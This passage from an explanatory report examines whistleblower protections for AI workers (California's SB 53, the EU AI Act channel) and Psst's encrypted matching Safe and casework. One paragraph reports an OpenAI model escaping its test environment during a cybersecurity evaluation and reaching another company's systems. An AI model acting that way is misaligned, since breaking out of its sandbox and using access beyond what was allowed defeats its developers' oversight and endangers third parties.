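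Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing in comments to San Francisco Public Press. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft, told the same reporter that the narrower scope was "concerning". Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

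Psst was not one of the bill's three sponsors. Its signature on the December letter does not show whether it had taken a position before the bill passed or what it thought of the September changes.

#### The threshold for reporting a danger

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The casualties or damage must arise from a single incident, and the model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI reads this definition as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

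A recent incident shows how hard this test is to meet. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this could have argued that the model would evade OpenAI's control. But SB 53's danger provision would have protected the employee only if they also had good reason to think the escape could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The AIWPA, by contrast, sets no minimum number of victims.

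Under SB 53, employees may warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and they do not have to prove their prediction. The high threshold for such a risk may still deter them, because the effects of a new AI system are difficult to estimate in advance. Employees may also report a violation that has hurt nobody, such as a false statement about safety. The requirement of actual harm applies to most of the critical safety incidents that companies must report to the state. Critics have sometimes made the law sound narrower than this. San Francisco Public Press concluded that it protects workers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe, and summarised its protection before harm as "Not protected".

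#### Reporting channels and penalties

Large developers must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report each month and the board each quarter. The process only partly meets the second principle of the Right to Warn letter, because the channel remains inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the company could probably work out who sent a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying.

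SB 53 also lets an employee use the anonymous channel on the basis of a good-faith belief, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone whose worry is sincere but poorly supported could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a worker who wins can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer carries much of the burden of proof.

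SB 53 would probably not protect the contractor in the earlier example, who found that a model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. An employee who ran the same tests would have a good case for protection after telling a manager or California's attorney general. Writing to a member of Congress would be riskier, because the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the law's term "federal authority" covers members of Congress. In its June paper, Psst had asked for protection in all these situations, and for reports of lesser risks too. Even a protected report may not lead to action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the danger breaks no law.

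### Company whistleblowing policies

Psst had earlier backed an appeal to the companies themselves. AIWI launched the "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. AIWI's announcement, *AI Companies*, lists Psst among the more than 30 organisations and experts that supported it. AIWI led the campaign, so the published arguments are AIWI's.

The main request was that AI companies publish the internal rules that tell staff what they can report, to whom, how the company will investigate and how it will protect those who report. AIWI calls this Level 1. At Level 2, a company would also publish results, such as how many reports it received, how it resolved them and how many of the people who made them later left the company.

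At the launch, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its policy, which it did after the dispute over its exit agreements. In the campaign's scorecard, AIWI rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Only OpenAI gets a "Yes" for Level 1, and none of the six reaches Level 2. Because the scorecard is undated, it is unclear from it whether any of the other five has published a policy since the launch.

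AIWI's best argument is that publishing a reporting policy does companies very little harm. A reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, and companies in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. Its evidence of benefits is less direct. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This suggests that internal reporting is useful, but it does not show that publishing the policy makes employees more likely to report.

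Some staff may be afraid even to ask about the rules. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. A public policy would let employees read the rules without alerting anyone. AIWI acknowledges that employees still could not tell from the policy whether the company follows it.

### The European reporting channel

Psst has made no known statement on Europe's AI Act Whistleblower Tool. It is also unclear whether Psst signed AIWI's *Joint statement on EU AI Act implementation*, an open letter urging the European Commission to strengthen its guidance on whistleblower protection.

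The Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or to certain AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. Other people can use a separate complaints tool, but not anonymously.

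Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and has fourteen working days to say whether it can handle the case. It must then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A secure inbox lets it ask follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's identity. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI was not a disinterested reviewer, since it had advised the Commission on the channel's policies. It thought the safeguards looked strong but could not verify them in practice.

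For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to prohibit retaliation, was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. That date almost certainly still applied after the EU amended the Act in July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the main delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, and the article on whistleblowers is in a different chapter. On 3 August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement had begun and that people could use the tool, but it did not mention retaliation.

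The directive's protection is broader than SB 53's in several respects. Koivula and Koch explain in their guide that it covers contractors, job applicants, volunteers, former workers and individuals who help someone report. A support organisation such as Psst does not qualify. Workers may disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. They may also go public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But they must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a breach of EU law, so a danger alone is not enough. The delay to the high-risk rules limits what people can report, because a company cannot break a duty that has not yet taken effect.

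The directive takes effect through each country's own laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late in extending theirs to the AI Act.

An employee in California can also use the European tool, but the directive protects them only if EU law governs their employment contract. AIWI suggests that US workers might instead qualify for protection through the SEC if their company has misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises them to consult a lawyer before sending anything.

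## Psst's interviews, service and casework

In interviews, Psst's founders have mostly explained why so many people never speak up, while whistleblower laws and company reporting policies help those who have already decided to. The founders argue that technology companies split up information and watch their staff, so each insider holds only a small piece of a story. They also argue that insiders who report together run less risk than one who reports alone.

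### The case for reporting together

Gibson set out this argument in *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article the Global Investigative Journalism Network published in late 2025. She said people now had "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". In her view, the technology industry learned from Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents, to lock down information and monitor employees more closely rather than to behave better.

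Reporters have found examples of both. Jones wrote that companies were increasingly keeping information in separate compartments, and that Meta had fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. TIME described employers putting monitoring software on phones and computers and using AI to look for unusual behaviour. Neither article measured how common these practices are.

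The first-mover problem makes matters worse, because whoever speaks first takes most of the risk without knowing whether anyone will follow. Mark MacGann, the Uber Files source who sits on Psst's board, admits he held back for many months, waiting for concerned colleagues to go first. In 2022 he took two suitcases of hard drives, phones and documents to a reporter in a Geneva hotel room. He told a webinar that employee surveillance now makes such a leak impossible.

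Gibson hopes that reporting together will make people safer and so persuade more of them to speak. But splitting up information also weakens the protection a group offers. A group hides its members well when many people had access to what it reveals. If only three people saw a test result, publishing it narrows the suspects to three, however many colleagues supply other pieces. The group could leave the result out, but its story would be weaker.

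Gibson applies the argument to AI in particular because there is so little regulation. Without regulation, she told Semafor, "we're going to need insiders to tell us what's going on".

### How the Safe works

Psst opened the Safe on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. TIME's report and Psst's deposit page together describe five steps:

1. The worker switches to a personal device with no work software on it, because an employer may log visits to the site from a work computer or network.
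2. The worker writes a description of the concern and picks the industry, employer and subject from drop-down menus.
3. The worker chooses to speak to a lawyer at once, to wait until someone else deposits a similar concern, or to save a private, dated record for later.
4. Psst's lawyers check whether the deposit matches another.
5. If there is a match and both people consent, Psst puts them in touch. With a lawyer's advice, they can then decide whether to go to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress, bring a lawsuit, or do nothing.

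It is unclear whether the private record works yet. In February 2025, Columbia Journalism Review described it as available, but GIJN reported later that year that it was not operational.

Workers who ask for contact, either immediately or after a match, confirm that they are seeking legal advice. The law generally keeps confidential what a client tells a lawyer in order to get advice. Psst describes the whole Safe as "protected under legal privilege", but that is less certain for a private record, because its author has not asked a lawyer for anything.

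Gibson told GIJN that she and her colleagues had loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto Vault, an encrypted tool for college students reporting sexual assault. Callisto uses unique identifiers to find students who have named the same attacker. Matching is harder for Psst because it has to judge whether two concerns are about the same problem.

Suppose one employee of an AI company deposits a note saying the company skipped a safety test, and another deposits one saying the company's public report listed the same test as complete. Together they have evidence of deception. But if one chose "safety" from the menu and the other chose "misleading statements", their selections would not match. Broader categories would pair people with unrelated complaints. A lawyer could tell whether the notes were related by reading both, but then someone at Psst would be reading deposits before there was a match.

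### Who can read a deposit

The Safe uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and a Psst lawyer, who has access to the decryption key, can read a message. TIME pointed out that an adversary could sue Psst to try to get the key. Legal privilege would be a defence in court, but it offers no protection against someone who ignores the law.

The Safe also runs in a web browser, so its users have to trust both the browser and the server that hosts the site. This makes it slightly more vulnerable than a messaging app such as Signal. It carries messages in only one direction, so any follow-up conversation has to move to such an app. Psst built the Safe on Hush Line, an open-source tip line. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that the Safe filled an important need but had "some security and usability tradeoffs".

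Even a perfectly secure Safe could not prevent retaliation against users once they speak out. AIWI followed six people who had made disclosures under their own names and found that only one still worked at the company where they had raised concerns. Another had won legal vindication but could not find work.

Gibson acknowledged the Safe's limits but argued that the status quo is riskier. If the public keeps relying on the shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers, she said, "there aren't going to be enough of them". This is a good reason to build a tool like the Safe, but an individual worker may have a safer option. AIWI's directory profile of Psst lists a Signal contact for urgent requests, which a worker can use without leaving anything in a browser-based store.

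Psst and TIME describe the protection of an unmatched deposit differently. Psst promises to keep it encrypted unless there is a match, after which the depositor can choose to have it decrypted and sent to the lawyers. TIME reports that the lawyers look for the matches and already have access to the key. Both accounts could be true if the lawyers compare only the menu selections, but depositors would then have to trust them not to read the descriptions, since the software would not stop them. Gibson told TIME that she wanted a later version in which "even I don't see it unless there's a match", which suggests that she could see deposits in the first version.

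Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked on that problem with Psst in 2025. Nora Trapp describes a prototype that encrypts a report on the worker's own device and splits it into fragments stored on servers run by separate organisations. Each server releases its fragment only when enough reports arrive about the same organisation and issue. Psst can then reassemble the report and decrypt it with its private key.

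With five servers and a quorum of three, for example, two dishonest operators could neither rebuild a report early nor block its release. Even if more of them colluded, they would get only encrypted text. The design would also make a lawsuit against Psst much less dangerous, because before a match Psst would have the key but no complete report to decrypt.

The lab also built ways for workers to prove where they work without giving their names. In one, the software generates a grocery list, and the worker emails it from a work account to a personal one, which looks to the employer like an ordinary errand. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature to the email. The worker then uploads the signed email, and the software checks that it came from the company and contains the right list.

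A better Safe of this kind was still in development in 2026. Psst's *About US* page, which also introduces a legal fellow for summer 2026, advertised for an engineer to build the next generation from prototypes by the lab and Lee. The planned version would use secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the server's administrator cannot see into. On its *Safe* page, Psst still promises encrypted matching for "upcoming versions".

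### The first-year figures

Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the Safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority wanted to stay anonymous. The matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns and information resembled those of an anonymous colleague, but Gibson could not give details. She hoped Psst would have a couple of hundred requests by the end of its second year and make more use of matching.

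These are Psst's own counts, and it has not published how many requests came from AI companies, other technology firms or government. The counts show that people wanted the service, but not whether it made anyone safer, because there is no comparison with similar workers who reported alone or went to another lawyer.

One match is too few to judge whether matching works, but the result is unsurprising. Fifty-five deposits spread across many employers and subjects will rarely overlap, and people who go straight to a lawyer may never join the waiting pool. Matching should improve quickly if more people choose to wait, because doubling the number of deposits roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Psst therefore has to persuade early users to wait while the pool is still too small to help most of them.

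Psst has published no newer count. Its February 2026 announcement of Gibson's promotion included no case figures, and its *Updates* page lists press coverage but no new figures.

AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Psst may have advised some of these insiders privately, but none of its four published cases came from a company developing the most advanced AI models. One is about Microsoft, one about WhatsApp, one about alleged fraud at the wedding company The Knot, and one about American militia groups.

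### The Microsoft and WhatsApp cases

In its first case, Psst represented a group of former Microsoft employees. They disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to decarbonise the economy. Karen Hao reported the story in The Atlantic, and Psst names Holly Alpine as one of the former employees it helped.

Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell which member of the group had supplied the information, so it could not target one person. The members could also turn to one another for support. This is Psst's best public example of the benefits of acting together, but it does not show that the matching system works, because the group made its disclosure before the Safe opened.

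Like the Right to Warn letter, the case involves concerns about activity that is generally legal, here the sale of AI to oil companies. But the former employees objected to what Microsoft's customers would do with its AI, whereas the letter was about the dangers of the systems themselves.

The WhatsApp case is even further from those concerns, as it is about alleged security failures that don't depend on AI. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at the messaging service, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. According to *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025), Baig alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He also alleged that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day.

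Baig says he raised the problems with senior managers in 2022 and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in January 2024. He says he complained to the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg about the complaint in December. He filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor in January 2025, and Meta dismissed him in February. Psst advised him on his disclosure and found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him, according to GIJN.

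As one of Baig's lawyers, Gibson said Meta could "fix the problems or attack the messenger", and had chosen to attack. In Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), a WhatsApp executive replied that Baig had been dismissed for poor performance and was now making "distorted claims". Another spokesperson said Baig had been a software engineering manager, not head of security. Gibson sent the reporter a press release and internal emails that used the disputed title.

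The court case depended on whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law on financial misconduct at publicly traded companies, covered Baig's reports. On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit but left him free to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp's security was as poor as he claimed.

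Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it still does not show that the managers who allegedly retaliated against him knew about his protected reports.

The ruling matters for AI workers, although the case is not about AI. Psst had warned in a June 2025 paper that workers relying on this law must connect a danger to a breach of law or a deception of investors. A safety researcher at Google or Microsoft who reported a dangerous model might have to do the same. Baig had legal help and had put his warnings in writing for years, but his first attempts still failed.

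### Departures from AI companies in autumn 2026

Google still had a non-disparagement clause two years after OpenAI retreated from its own. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli and US militaries. She then spoke publicly despite a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

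Liguori's account does not fit the first-mover problem well, because she already knew that many colleagues shared her concern. She and more than 600 of them had petitioned Google's chief executive against a contract with the Pentagon. She was ready to lose her job, but told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Matching would have added little for someone in her position, though a free lawyer could have helped.

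OpenAI also faced criticism that autumn, when Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered reports that the company had ousted safety experts. One campaigner said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe".

Psst is not known to have commented publicly on Liguori's case, the reported dismissals at OpenAI or that autumn's other resignations from AI companies. According to Psst's summary, its board chair, Mary Inman, had earlier spoken to the Financial Times about a "perfect storm" brewing for whistleblowers in Britain and about the United States possibly losing whistleblowers to other countries. Psst's notice for a 2026–27 legal fellow also mentions planned work on nondisclosure agreements and on amicus briefs, which outside groups submit to courts to influence a case.
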